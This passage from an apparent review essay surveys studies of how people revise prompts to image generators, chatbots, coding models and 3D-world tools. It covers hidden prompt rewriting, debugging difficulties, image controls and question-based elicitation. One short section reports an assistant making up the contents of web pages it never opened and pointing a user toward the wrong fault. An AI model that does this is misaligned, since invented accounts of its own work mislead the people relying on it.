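With s = 1 and k = 0.01, doubling θ from 0.5 to 1 cuts the optimal effort from 7.8 to 4.6, because the better model gets close to the target with less work. Participants instead put more effort into the better model. In the formula, more effort improves the result on any model, but DALL-E 2 seems to have reached a point where more description no longer helped.

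Some of the changes people made between tries didn't help, and scores dipped on the second try with both models. Jahani and colleagues found that many second prompts referred back to the first, as in a conversation, although people had been told that the model had no memory of earlier prompts. Most had stopped doing this by the third try. The change was purely prompt adaptation, since neither the target nor their aim had changed.

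People also tended to keep more of a prompt's wording, and add to it, when it happened to produce a better picture than it usually would. They had no way of knowing that the same words would normally do worse. The wording people keep therefore partly reflects luck, which makes it less reliable evidence of what works or what they want.

Experience with other tools didn't obviously help. People who said they programmed frequently did worse on average, and those who rarely used generative AI did somewhat better. These are only correlations, but they count slightly against the idea that prompting skill carries over from one model to another.

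### Could the model have made the picture at all?

The targets in the DALL-E experiment came from stock-image sites, so neither model may have been able to produce a close copy whatever the prompt. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, removed this problem by having each model generate its own targets. They split the shortfall between what a person wants and what they get into two parts:

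shortfall = (best possible output − best the model can make) + (best the model can make − what the person gets)

They call the first part the producibility gap and the second the steerability gap. If the model has already made the target, the producibility gap is zero and only the steerability gap remains.

The researchers tested ten image models, including DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, with 277 people, 554 targets and five tries per target. Other people rated 60% of the copies as unsatisfactory, and the fifth try was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers found similar trouble with text when they asked people to get a language model to reproduce a headline without using the words that appeared only in the target. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results.

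One of the study's measures helps distinguish model errors from omissions in the prompt. Judges saw a prompt, the target and the picture the prompt had produced, and said which picture the prompt described better. They chose the target 54% of the time for first prompts and 62% for fifth prompts. If a prompt fits both pictures equally well because it leaves things out, judges should choose the target about half the time, so the 54% is compatible with omission alone. The 62% suggests that by the fifth try people had often written down details that the model then got wrong.

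Vafa and colleagues also asked how much of people's improvement came from simply making several attempts. They had a language model write variations on each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the pictures, then compared the best picture from these blind rewrites with the best from the person's own revisions. With the same number of tries, the blind rewrites achieved 52% of the person's improvement, and with 20 tries they achieved 87%. Someone who gets a better picture on their fifth try may therefore have learned little about how to ask for it.

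This objection applies less to the DALL-E experiment, which scores each prompt on the average of ten pictures rather than on the best one. But its participants had to make ten tries and were paid for good ones, whereas most Midjourney users stopped after one or two prompts, before they could have learned much.

*A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts* (Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues, 2025) was a smaller study with more tries per person. Twenty students each copied ten target images, with ten prompts for each, and then ranked their own ten copies of each image from most to least like the target. The tenth try came first in 44 of the 150 rankings that the researchers analysed, compared with about 15 if later tries were no better than earlier ones. The students may have used the tenth try differently because they knew it was their last.

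The paper concludes that the gains fade after the sixth try, but its estimates don't support this very well. The average likeness score was 0.053 lower on the first try than on the tenth, and 0.023 lower on the sixth. So it rose by 0.030 over the first five steps and by 0.023 over the last four, which is nearly the same pace. From the seventh try onwards, the difference from the tenth is too small to be statistically significant, but that doesn't mean improvement had stopped.

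The same study compared CLIP's scores with the students' own rankings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, two versions of CLIP agreed with the students at 0.62 and 0.53, and the best of the four measures reached 0.69. Showing students the scores as they worked made no detectable difference to their progress. CLIP clearly captures some of the similarity people see, but a difference of 0.008 on the CLIP scale may be too small for anyone to notice in a single pair of pictures. Jahani and colleagues also repeated their analysis with DreamSim, a measure designed to match human judgements of similarity more closely, and found model and prompting effects of 54% and 45%.

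### When the system rewrites the prompt

GPT-4 secretly rewrote the prompts of some DALL-E 3 users. They had the same image model as the other DALL-E 3 users and wrote prompts of about the same length, but they beat the DALL-E 2 users by only 0.0069. The rewriting removed 58% of the gain from the better model (margin of error 40% to 76%). The true loss could be larger, because GPT-4 also changed many prompts in the group it was supposed to leave alone.

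The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 often added details that weren't in the target or slightly changed the meaning. GPT-4 had only the participant's prompt to work from. If the prompt didn't mention the background, GPT-4 could add a likely one, but it usually didn't match the target's.

Jahani and colleagues also showed the targets to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, and had it write prompts to reproduce them. On the easiest target, its prompts scored 0.944, compared with the participants' average of 0.892. So a language model can write better prompts than the average participant when it can see the target, even though it can undo much of what participants achieved when it has only their words.

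This seems to conflict with the blind rewrites that recovered half of people's improvement, but the two experiments handled bad guesses differently. Vafa and colleagues kept whichever rewrite came closest to the target, so bad guesses did no harm. In the DALL-E experiment, GPT-4 made one guess and the participant could not reject it. Guessing at unstated details is much safer if someone who knows the goal can reject the guess.

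In the summer of 2025 Jahani and colleagues ran a second experiment with the same models but an open goal. They asked people to design a logo from a short brief. One brief was for a family brewery in Vermont, whose logo had to include a pine tree, hops and barley. The analysis covered 1,857 participants. DALL-E 3 again did better, but this time the model effect accounted for about 93% of the gain. Changes in people's prompts accounted for only 7%, which was not statistically significant. Hidden rewriting of prompts did no detectable harm. Scores with rewriting were 3.2% higher, a difference well within the margin of error.

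Rewriting didn't make the logos worse by a general standard. Many different logos satisfy the brief, so an added detail is less likely to be wrong. But a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, judged which of two logos suited the brief better, and nobody measured whether the participants got the logo they had in mind. The researchers also tried human raters, who disagreed so much on many briefs that their scores were unstable. If the baker had taken part and wanted an ochre emblem, a handsome blue one could still have won the comparison. The experiment therefore leaves open how often rewriting overrides a preference that someone had and didn't state.

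### Rewriting in newer systems

DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 are now old. By August 2026, OpenAI's *Image generation* guide listed two versions of a model called gpt-image-2.5, which can edit an existing picture, so people can change one part without describing the whole scene again. Nobody has repeated the copying experiment with these models, and the 58% may not hold for them.

Automatic rewriting is still in use, however. According to OpenAI, when developers use its image tool through one of its main language models, that model revises the prompt. The service returns the revised text to the developer, who may or may not show it to the user. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* page, customers who run DALL-E 3 on its Azure cloud service can't turn the rewriting off. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes prompt rewriters as common practice among open-source image models.

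Developers have good reasons for this. Many people type a few words and are happy with any attractive result, so they have no preference about most of the details they leave out. Boogu-Image's rewriter is also meant to avoid needless embellishment. It infers what the user meant and resolves ambiguities, for instance when someone writes "add a title" without saying what the title is. But if the user already has a title in mind, the rewriter can't determine it from those three words.

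More reasoning can even make the results worse. *Maestro* (2025), which describes a system that improves image prompts over several rounds, reports that when a user asks for something fantastical, the language model may treat the request as illogical and "fix" it. Later rounds then build on the altered version, so the system includes a step that checks revisions against the original prompt. That step can catch a contradiction of what the user wrote, but not an addition that fits the user's words and clashes with something they left unsaid. In the user study for *POET* (2025), a tool that expands prompts to make the results more varied, some pictures ended up far from what people had asked for.

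Hiding the rewrite also leads people to draw the wrong lesson from a bad result. Suppose the baker asks for a loaf on a white background, GPT-4 adds a rustic table, and she replies "no table". She may think her first prompt was unclear, although she never mentioned a table. If the log stores only her prompts, developers will see her adding a new condition on the second try. If it also stores the rewritten prompt, they can at least see that she was objecting to GPT-4's addition.

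## Non-experts revising prompts: trouble finding out what went wrong

Hidden rewriting can lead people to draw the wrong lesson from a bad output, but they also do so when they can see every word the model received. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked ten people with little prompting experience to improve a chatbot that talks amateur cooks through a recipe. The participants used BotDesigner, a tool the researchers had built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They wrote instructions in plain English, chatted with the bot, and changed the instructions when they disliked a reply.

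BotDesigner also supported systematic tests of a prompt, but the participants worked opportunistically. They noticed a problem in one conversation, changed the prompt, and checked whether the problem had gone. They tended to stop there if it had, but if it persisted, they often decided that the model couldn't do what they wanted.

One conversation is poor evidence of whether a prompt works. Suppose the current instructions work in 50% of conversations and a revision would raise that to 70%. Someone who tries each version once has a 35% chance of seeing the revision do better, a 15% chance of seeing it do worse, and a 50% chance of seeing no difference. Stopping at the first success is also risky. A prompt that fails in 30% of conversations will pass a single test 70% of the time, but ten in a row only about 3% of the time.

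The participants also instructed the bot as they would a person. They preferred telling it how to behave to showing it examples of good replies, although examples often worked well with GPT-3. If the baker tells a new shop assistant to be friendlier, she can expect the assistant to work out what that means at the till, but GPT-3 might follow the same instruction in one reply and not in the next.

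The gulf of envisioning concerns what people can foresee before they write a prompt. The BotDesigner participants had trouble later, when they had an output and needed to work out why it was wrong. The study can't show how common this is, because it had only ten participants and used a model that is now obsolete, but a larger study of students tracked one kind of misdiagnosis edit by edit.

### Rewording a prompt that lacks information

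*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had each taken one programming course. Students saw a few test cases and described in words a function that would pass them. An OpenAI coding model wrote the function from the description alone, and the platform ran the tests on it. The goal was fixed, as it was for the people copying pictures with DALL-E, so unformed preferences can explain very little of the students' difficulty.

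One task was to add up a grocery bill with sales tax. The tests expected answers to two decimal places, and most students succeeded on their second try by adding an instruction about rounding. One student never mentioned rounding. The student first made a trivial change to the wording, then added detail to the description of the grocery list's structure, which was already good enough. The student then added one more missing detail and gave up at a point where many others had succeeded by adding the rounding instruction.

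To find out how typical this was, experienced programming teachers listed the pieces of information, or *clues*, that each task called for, and marked which ones students included in 303 threads. Final prompts that contained every clue succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 40% for those missing at least one. Some incomplete prompts worked because the function's name revealed the missing information, or because the student had written the expected answers into the prompt. The researchers chose the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts contained, which explains part of the gap in success rates.

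Students often got stuck in cycles, where they edited the prompt and got back a set of test results they had already seen. Only 30% of threads with a cycle ended in success, compared with 72% of the others. About 90% of the edits in cycles involved missing clues, yet in 75% of the edits students only reworked clues that were already there. Some of these reworked clues usefully gained detail, but just over half stayed at the same level of detail, so roughly 40% of all edits in cycles gave the model no new information. Of the 44 threads that escaped from a cycle, 33 did so when the student added a clue or more detail.

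The researchers also tested wording by swapping students' technical terms for near-synonyms in 65 ways and running the altered prompts on two newer models. Replacing loose terms with standard ones did not reliably improve the results. Some swaps in the other direction, such as "print" for "return", made the results worse, but those two words mean different things in a program.

In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) studied 120 beginners who struggled to write and edit prompts. Many saw their own vocabulary as a main obstacle. People in the BotDesigner study made the opposite mistake, blaming the model for failures that a different prompt might have fixed. Sometimes the model is at fault. Three students asked for code to capitalise every other letter of a word, and the code did so but also moved all the capitals to the front.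 A student sees the same failed test whether the model made an error or the prompt left something out.

### What people undo

Desmond and Brachman (2024), in *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise*, studied an internal IBM platform where employees try out prompts on various language models. They sampled long sessions with frequent edits from the records of 1,712 people in September 2023, dropped sessions that weren't focused on one task, and labelled 1,523 edits in the remaining 57 sessions. The records were anonymous, so we don't know how experienced the users were.

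They most often edited the context, meaning the documents, questions and examples included in a prompt. Task instructions came second, followed by labels such as "Instruction:". The most common type of edit changed the wording but kept the meaning the same or similar (602 cases). There were also 479 additions, 306 changes of meaning and 258 removals.

Many context edits were not corrections. People wrote their instructions with one document and then swapped in others to see whether the instructions still worked, which is the kind of testing the BotDesigner participants neglected. The interface also added each output to the prompt, so continuing or clearing a test conversation produced more context edits.

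Other habits made it harder to find out what went wrong. In 22% of cases people changed several things in the prompt at once, and in about one edit in five they also changed the settings. A typical session involved three models. If someone changes the instruction, the document and the model together and the output improves, they can't tell which change helped.

People also reversed themselves. Overall, 11% of edits undid or redid an earlier one, but the share depended heavily on the part of the prompt:

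| Part of the prompt | Edits that undid or redid an earlier one |
|---|---|
| What to do when the model doesn't know | 40% |
| Length of the output | 25% |
| Labels | 24% |
| Role for the model to play | 18% |
| Context, task or output format | 8–9% |

Desmond and Brachman suggest that people forgot what they had already tried, or found that these edits did little or had unexpected effects. A careful tester might also remove an instruction to check whether it matters. None of these explanations implies that the person now wanted something different. Someone who deletes "If you don't know, respond with []" presumably still doesn't want invented answers, and may have found that the instruction fails to prevent them.

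### "Is it AI or is it me?"

Mahdavi Goloujeh, Sullivan and Magerko (2024), in *Is It AI or Is It Me?*, interviewed 19 people who already used an image generator. The study identified getting the AI to match what users intend and mastering prompt writing as two barriers. When a picture comes out badly, users can seldom tell why from the picture alone. The prompt may have been poor, the model may be unable to produce the scene, or the same prompt may work on the next attempt.

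Trying again helps only if it takes little time and effort. In *From Prompts to Worlds*, Pyae (2026) observed 24 people using Marble, a commercial system that turns a description into a 3D environment the user can walk around in. Each world took roughly 8 to 16 minutes to generate, and participants then had to explore it to find out what was wrong. They used only text prompts, although Marble accepts other kinds of input.

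Several participants started with a deliberately simple prompt to see how Marble would respond. Such a prompt gives little information about the world the person eventually wants. When they revised, they mostly added things such as people, objects or a time of day, even when they were dissatisfied with the layout or scale. Their prompts also came to resemble the descriptions that Marble's AI generated, with more terms for style and lighting.

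When small changes seemed to do nothing, people started again. One participant added to his prompt, but the second world looked no different from the first, so he wrote a new prompt from scratch and got exactly what he wanted. He may have learned how to prompt Marble or just been lucky. The word-overlap rule from the Midjourney study could put his last prompt in a separate thread, making it look like a success on the first try.

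Pyae blames the system for most failed revisions. Participants often knew what they wanted to change but couldn't find their earlier prompt or ran out of credits. This convincingly explains why people stopped. Pyae also attributes trouble with layout to the limits of language rather than a lack of skill, but the evidence for that is weaker. Most participants didn't describe the layout, so it is unclear how well Marble would have followed a precise description. One participant did ask for a single table and three people on a sofa, and Marble didn't reliably produce them, which is a model error. The study didn't compare participants' prompts with expert prompts, which could have shown how often the participants were at fault.

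Fan and Liu (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks*, surveyed 234 students, 72.2% of whom agreed that they could refine a prompt after the first response to get a better result. This was the highest figure for any of the five prompting skills in the survey. But when invited to describe their difficulties, some students reported that revising hadn't helped. One had described things "in great detail" and still felt misunderstood. Another said that repeated requests for changes confused the model and made its output worse.

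Fan and Liu conclude that being willing to revise a prompt is different from being able to tell what is wrong with it. The studies of actual prompts support that distinction better than the survey does. Only about 30 students commented, about 12 of them on getting the model to understand what they meant, and nobody watched them write prompts. Some of the stated preferences also conflict, since at least a third of the students must have agreed both that they keep instructions short and that they specify every detail at the start.

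### Which mistakes better models have removed

Some requests that used to be mistakes are now reasonable. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked at Python conversations in WildChat from 2023 and 2024, when its assistant could only read and write text. They found 450 conversations in which people asked for something it couldn't do. In 221 of them the user expected it to read a web page or other online material, and in others the user wanted it to run code or draw a picture. Many assistants can now do all of these things. (The researchers acknowledge that some users may just have been testing the limits.)

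Their data also show that people learn more from a failure they can see. By a rough automatic count, the assistant explicitly admitted a limit in only about a quarter of the conversations about web access. Elsewhere it made up the contents of pages it had never opened. In one case it wrote code for a weather dataset but guessed the column names. When the code failed, it told the user to check that the dataset had loaded, which sent the user looking in the wrong place for the fault.

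Of the 144 users (identified by IP address) who expected web access, 18% made the same mistake in another conversation. None of the 62 who asked for pictures or other non-text output repeated theirs. This may be because a missing picture is obvious, whereas an invented summary looks like a real one. But users who asked for non-text output may also have left for another tool when they didn't get it.

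Clumsy language also seems to matter less than people fear. Some Marble participants worried about their English, but the system often turned imperfect sentences into coherent scenes. Missing information is harder to overcome. Lucchetti and colleagues found that the students' prompts were still difficult for Llama 3.1, a family of models from 2024.

With newer systems, people have also had to learn how much to ask for. Agents carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes users who hesitated over what a prompt might set off. Some typed only the first step, expecting to continue from there, but the agent treated it as the whole task. Others wrote long instructions to keep the agent from going astray. Yet some were pleasantly surprised by how much it did with little guidance, and one came to see it as an administrative assistant. Treating an agent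 like a person can be a fair starting point, though this was often a mistake with GPT-3.

None of these studies repeats the BotDesigner experiment with a current model, so they don't show whether people have become better at testing prompts. A more reliable model could even encourage people to keep testing too little, because they would see fewer failures. If a prompt fails in one conversation out of twenty, someone who tests it once has a 95% chance of missing the problem.

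### Reading someone else's revisions

The thread of the student who gave up on the grocery bill shows several attempts and a longer explanation of the list. A reader might wrongly infer that the model had misunderstood the list and that the student didn't care about rounding. The condition that would have fixed the code was part of what the student wanted all along, but it never appears in the thread. Training a model on that thread would teach it to pay more attention to lists.

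A revision like this shows what the person thought would help. That is often what they wanted, especially when they add a condition that makes sense on its own, such as night-time in a 3D world. But the revision may not match their complaint. Someone who dislikes the layout of a room might ask for more furniture, and a model could add it perfectly without fixing the layout. A deleted condition is even weaker evidence of what the person wanted, because they may have given up on it, as the baker did with lettering.

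Some failures don't lead to a revision. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses the term *invisible* for failures that the user doesn't notice or react to, as when a model drops a requirement without saying so. Even when people react, they may not name the fault. In the college pilot by Ojewale and colleagues, repeated prompts failed to produce a usable answer in 10 conversations, about 22% of the total. The researchers could make sense of most failures only by reading the transcript together with the student's note. One student complained in a note that the writing "still sounded very AI", a fault that the transcript alone didn't reveal.

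Developers can check part of a person's diagnosis by running the old and new prompts many times each. If both fail equally often, the revision probably missed the cause, and any good result after it was luck. If several things changed at once, as in the IBM sessions, developers would have to test each change separately. This method works well for the students' code because anyone can run the code's tests. For a logo or a wedding toast, developers would have to ask the person which outputs were acceptable.

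## Settings, sketches and choices: steering images without more words

Someone can dislike a picture without having the words for what is wrong with it. Most image generators now also let users press a button for variations, move a slider, paint over part of the picture, or upload a picture of their own. Each of these can convey something awkward to put in a prompt. They also leave a different kind of record, because users rarely give a reason for a click.

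### What each control can convey

Midjourney can vary a finished picture at two strengths. According to its *Variations* page, Subtle changes small details and suits a picture the user likes overall, while Strong keeps the main idea and changes much of the rest. The baker can ask for more pictures like this one without working out what she likes about it. But she can't tell Midjourney what to keep, so if she picked a logo for its colour, a strong variation may change the colour and keep the loaf.

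Region editing lets a user select the part of an image they want changed. According to Midjourney's *Vary Region* page, a larger selection gives the model more room for new detail. A user may therefore select a large area to get a bigger change, even if they only dislike one thing inside it.

A *seed* is the number that determines the random noise an image generator starts from. Adobe's *Understanding Firefly API Seeds* recommends reusing a seed to get similar images from separate requests. Reusing a seed also helps people see how their words affect the image, although the seed itself doesn't express a preference. If the baker changes "friendly" to "cheerful" and keeps the seed, most of the difference between the two pictures comes from the new word rather than from chance. Midjourney's *Seeds* page compares this to a control in an experiment, but warns that a seed can't store a style and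 may not work as expected in a later session.

Sliders suit requests for a bit more or a bit less, although the user usually still has to name the thing to change. Many of them work badly. Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026), in *UniSlider*, describe dead zones where moving the slider changes nothing, jumps where a small movement transforms the picture, and reversals where moving it forward undoes part of the edit. They define an ideal slider by the equation:

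D(original, picture at s) = s × D(original, full edit)

Here s is the slider's position from 0 to 1, and D measures how different two pictures look. When the slider is halfway, the picture should look half as different from the original as the fully edited picture does. The researchers trained an image editor to come close to this, and people in their user study preferred it to earlier methods.

An uneven slider also leaves a misleading record of what the user wants. Suppose the baker's warmth slider does nothing up to 0.7 and turns the loaf bright orange at 0.75. She wants ochre and dislikes the orange, so she goes back to 0.7 and gives up, and her final setting makes it look like she prefers cold blue.

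She could instead upload a photograph of her shopfront, so she wouldn't have to name the exact shade. According to Midjourney's *Image Prompts* page, the system uses such pictures as inspiration for content, composition and colours, so she may get the ochre, the shop door or both. She can adjust the influence of the photograph as a whole, but not of its colour alone. A related tool, *Omni Reference*, has a strength setting from 1 to 1,000 that controls how much detail carries over. Midjourney advises most users to stay below 400 because higher values can give unpredictable results, so a low setting may reflect that advice even when the user wanted a close match.

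### Two design students with opposite experiences

In *Understanding designers’ experiences with generative AI through user interaction pattern analysis*, Ranscombe, Tan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 industrial design students using Midjourney in a hackathon to design an emergency product for people at risk from forest fires. In a questionnaire afterwards, the students strongly agreed that Midjourney helped them produce many ideas, but were closer to neutral about whether it helped them refine a design.

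The researchers then examined the two students whose answers differed most. The dissatisfied student entered 179 prompts, edited regions 54 times, and made 32 strong remixes, which are variations with an edited prompt. This student began by remixing whole pictures, then switched to region editing and stayed with it. The designs remained variations on a handheld gadget. The enthusiastic student entered 161 prompts, shorter on average, and used a wider mix of controls: 23 region edits, 21 subtle remixes and 19 reference images. That student moved between bags and jackets, and tended to start each phase with large changes and finish with small ones.

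Ranscombe and colleagues suggest that tools should give the model more freedom early in a project and the designer more control later. That is sensible advice, but comparing two students chosen for being opposites can't show that the controls caused the difference between them. The dissatisfied student may have settled on a gadget early and had only details left to edit.

The researchers also tracked how similar each prompt's wording was to that of the three before it. Their graph for the enthusiastic student has gaps where the student used reference images without text. Studies of wording, including the one of 107,051 Midjourney threads, miss such revisions.

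### Typing, drawing, or both

*Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations* (Park, George and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can ask for changes to a picture more easily by drawing on it. Seventeen professional designers and 13 design students each tried three methods. With text, they painted over an area using a mouse and typed an instruction. With the pen, they drew arrows, circles, rough shapes or handwritten labels on the picture. With the third method, they could use text, the pen or both.

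Participants had to make seven changes to bring a picture close to a target: adding an object, changing an object's shape, adding a pattern, copying a pattern from another object, and turning, resizing and moving objects. They could retry each change up to three times. Later they spent about 15 minutes refining a picture of their own with both methods available. The researchers timed the seven changes, logged what people typed and drew, and asked participants to rate their workload and how clearly they could express what they wanted.

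The pen was faster than text for copying a pattern and for turning, resizing or moving an object, but the researchers found no significant difference for the other three types of change. Turning an object took 16.9 seconds on average with the pen and 30.3 seconds with text. These times exclude the wait for the model, which was 10 to 15 seconds for most edits, or about as long as the pen saved when turning an object.

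When participants could choose, 27 of the 30 combined text and drawing to add an object, because they had to convey both what it was and where it went. They mostly used arrows to move things. They relied more on text to change an object's shape, since typing "double-decker bus" is easier than drawing one. One participant would type "golden retriever" because "the AI knows what it looks like better than I can sketch". Participants also preferred text for changes to the whole picture, such as lighting or style.

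Participants rated the combined method highest for working step by step, at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for the pen and 4.8 for text. But nobody measured whether the finished pictures were closer to the targets, so the study supports claims about speed and confidence better than claims about accuracy. Participants also used a mouse in the text condition and a pen in the others, so some of the time saved may come from the device.

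In the pen condition, a language model converted each drawing into a written instruction. The researchers limited it to the seven kinds of edit that the tasks called for, which made an arrow much easier to interpret. The image model worked from written instructions in every condition, so the pen's main benefit was to save people from writing them.

Some participants typed what they had already drawn, to make sure that the system understood. This repetition was a form of prompt adaptation, though a developer reading the log might mistake it for emphasis. These participants also had a target to copy, whereas someone who hasn't decided where an object should go can't draw an arrow to the right place.

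### Choosing a question by how much it will reveal

People who can't describe or draw what they want may still recognise it. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, built a system around this ability, called APE for short. It works as follows:

1. The person types a short request, such as "an app icon for hiking". A language model turns it into a list of features and their values.
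2. The model proposes features that the request leaves out, such as the main object or the lighting, with several possible values for each.
3. The model generates a sample of complete intents that fit the list so far. If half of them include a mountain, the system puts the probability that the person wants a mountain at 50%.
4. The system scores the possible questions and displays the best one as a row of pictures. It generates them from the same seed and changes only the part of the prompt that concerns the feature in question.
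5. The person clicks a picture, or selects "Other" and types an answer. The system adds the answer to the list, which the person can see and edit.

The person can answer more questions or press Submit. Once they submit, a language model turns the list into a prompt suited to the image model.

The score for a question is:

score = α × H, where H = −(the sum of p × log₂ p over all the possible answers)

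Here p is the probability of each answer, and α is a weight for how much the feature matters. H is the *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the person answers reliably, H equals the *expected information gain*, the average amount the system learns from an answer.

Suppose the baker types her first request and the model imagines eight complete logos, all equally likely. Picking out one of eight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Four of the logos include the bakery's name and four don't, so a question about lettering halves the possibilities:

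H = −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit

Seven of the logos have a white background and one has a black background. A question about the background gains less:

H = −(⅞ log₂ ⅞ + ⅛ log₂ ⅛) ≈ 0.54 bits

If she chooses black, only one logo remains and the system gains all 3 bits, but the chance of that is one in eight. If she chooses white, seven remain and the gain is only 0.19 bits. The average gain, weighted by probability, is 0.54 bits. The system will therefore ask about lettering, unless it gives the background a much higher weight. If the background counted twice as much, that question would score 1.09 and come first.

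The method's weakness is that its probabilities come from the imagined logos. If all eight are blue, a question about colour has zero entropy and the system won't ask it, even though colour is what the baker cares about. She can still add "ochre" to the list herself, but then she is describing what she wants in words again.

### How well the picture questions work

Wen and colleagues first tested APE with *simulated users*, language models that play the person. On 29 professional design tasks from a collection called IDEA-Bench, the simulated user answered questions according to a written brief. The researchers then measured how closely the resulting pictures matched reference pictures made from that brief. They used DreamSim and a second measure, DINOv2, and higher scores are better on both:

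| Method | DINOv2 | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.471 | 0.554 |
| Automatic rewriting, no questions | 0.513 | 0.557 |
| Questions a language model chose freely | 0.596 | 0.611 |
| APE | 0.613 | 0.621 |

APE improved on the original prompt by 30.2% on DINOv2 and 12.1% on DreamSim. But most of that gain came simply from asking questions. A language model that chose its own questions, without calculating their expected information, achieved 88% of APE's gain on DINOv2 and 85% on DreamSim. The remaining difference is much smaller than the reported margins of error. Rewriting the prompt without asking anything helped far less, much like GPT-4's hidden rewriting in the DALL-E copying experiment. APE's improvements were smaller on a second collection, made up of 30 everyday cases.

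The researchers then recruited 128 people, gave half of them APE and half an ordinary prompt box, and asked each to make a picture of their own idea within 15 minutes. People who used APE rated alignment with what they wanted 19.8% higher, at about 5.5 on a seven-point scale compared with about 4.6 for the others. The questions covered how well the system helped people instruct it and judge its output, so the figure isn't purely a rating of the final picture.

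APE users also needed fewer attempts at the full picture, averaging 4.88 compared with 8.06 for people with a prompt box. But they answered 676 picture questions in total, more than ten each. If those count as rounds too, APE users reacted to pictures more often. The researchers found no significant difference in workload, so answering a question was presumably easier than rewriting a prompt.

Some participants gave answers they hadn't thought of before being asked. One wrote, "The question about lighting made me realize I cared about that." Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation assumes people already have preferences to uncover.

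A click can turn an open detail into a requirement. If the baker doesn't care about the background but clicks white to move on, her list will include a white background. Participants rated only 53% of the questions as useful, and some wanted an easier way to skip them. One participant's request for a bedroom grew from 21 words to 160, including under-furniture lighting and a floor with no rugs. Some of those details may have mattered a lot to the participant, and others hardly at all.

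### Changes people want and don't request

*Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) looked at what people leave unsaid when they don't have a system like APE that keeps asking them. The researchers showed ten people interfaces that Claude had generated in advance for learning about credit scores, drafting a cover letter and planning an event. Participants said what they would change in each interface, what they would prefer instead, and whether they would actually make the change.

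They came up with 332 changes:

| What they wanted to change | Requests |
|---|---|
| How a component behaves | 123 |
| How it represents information | 58 |
| How much it shows at once | 52 |
| Its form | 42 |
| Whether it is there at all | 34 |
| What it emphasises | 23 |

Participants often wanted different things from the same component. One wanted to click into a budget pie chart for more detail, another wanted a plain list, and a third didn't care about the proportions at all.

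Many of the reasons people stayed silent had little to do with being satisfied. Shadows and rounded corners made an interface look finished, so people didn't think of it as something they could change. One participant said that after seeing the result, he couldn't think of anything better. Others knew what they wanted but feared that a prompt would change too much. One was "afraid that it would not know where 'here' is" and decided to request only big changes. Another had once asked a system to add something, but the model mistakenly rebuilt the interface, so he concluded that editing wasn't possible and stopped asking for changes.

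People asked to look for changes will find more of them than they would in ordinary use, and many of the 332 were probably minor. Kim and colleagues' next study was closer to ordinary use. Twelve people used a system that placed small question marks, alternatives and empty slots in the interfaces it generated, next to a normal prompt box. They rated 169 of the preferences that came up, and said that 63% had emerged when they saw one of these cues and 37% had already been on their minds.

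This is a rare direct estimate of what share of preferences were unformed and what share were unexpressed. The estimate is rough because people may misremember what they were thinking before they saw an option, and because the system chose what to ask about. The researchers also found eleven wishes that participants never expressed by any means. One person thought some tabs could be merged but was "too lazy to edit that".

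Prompt logs undercount dissatisfaction because a person who wants ten changes but requests none leaves the same record as a person who is delighted. Small faults are especially likely to go unreported, since people who fear breaking the whole design will mention only the large ones. If developers treat silence as approval, they will train the model to repeat those small faults.

Some preferences appear only when someone sees an alternative. One participant said she would probably have been satisfied if she hadn't seen other options. In that case, a log that recorded her as satisfied would have been accurate at the time, but she would have missed a version she liked better.

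Participants acted on only 42% of the marks, but they rated the rest just as welcome. Some had looked at the alternatives and preferred what they had. Others took none of the options but valued being prompted to think. So someone who leaves a direct question unanswered may be indifferent, but they may also approve of what they have or have thought more about it.

### What easier expression leaves to do

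Better controls mainly save people rounds of prompting when they know what they want but can't get it across. Park and colleagues tested this situation by giving people a target, and Wen and colleagues simulated it by giving a language model a fixed brief. Controls can also spare people some prompt adaptation, because people can use an arrow or a click without learning which words a model responds to. But people also pick up new habits with these controls, such as typing out what an arrow already shows.

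Users can still run into model errors or be unsure what they want. Some APE users got the wrong colours or lost details they had already settled, and Wen and colleagues suggest that the image model may be the cause. APE does make it easier for users to decide what they want by showing a row of options for one feature at a time.

People may make more changes when changes are easier to express. If the baker can shift the loaf's colour in a second, she may try six shades instead of typing one prompt and settling for orange. Her log would contain more revisions, and she would probably have a better logo.

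## Grading outputs changes the standard they are graded by

By the time the baker has tried her sixth shade of orange, her standard for judging the loaf may have changed. *Criteria drift* is a change in a person's standards for good output caused by looking at outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Who Validates the Validators?* after watching software developers try to write down their standards.

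Developers who run one prompt on thousands of inputs can't read every output, so they write automatic checks. A check can be a few lines of code, such as a word count. For qualities that are hard to program, such as tone, it can be an instruction to an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades outputs. Judges make mistakes of their own, so somebody has to make sure that they grade as the developer would. Shankar and colleagues built a tool called EvalGen to help with this:

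1. A language model reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to.
2. The model writes several candidate checks for each criterion.
3. Meanwhile, the developer gives sample outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen picks the check that best matches those grades.

Two numbers describe the match. *Coverage* is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, and the *false failure rate* is the share of good outputs that they reject by mistake. EvalGen combines the two into one score:

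alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

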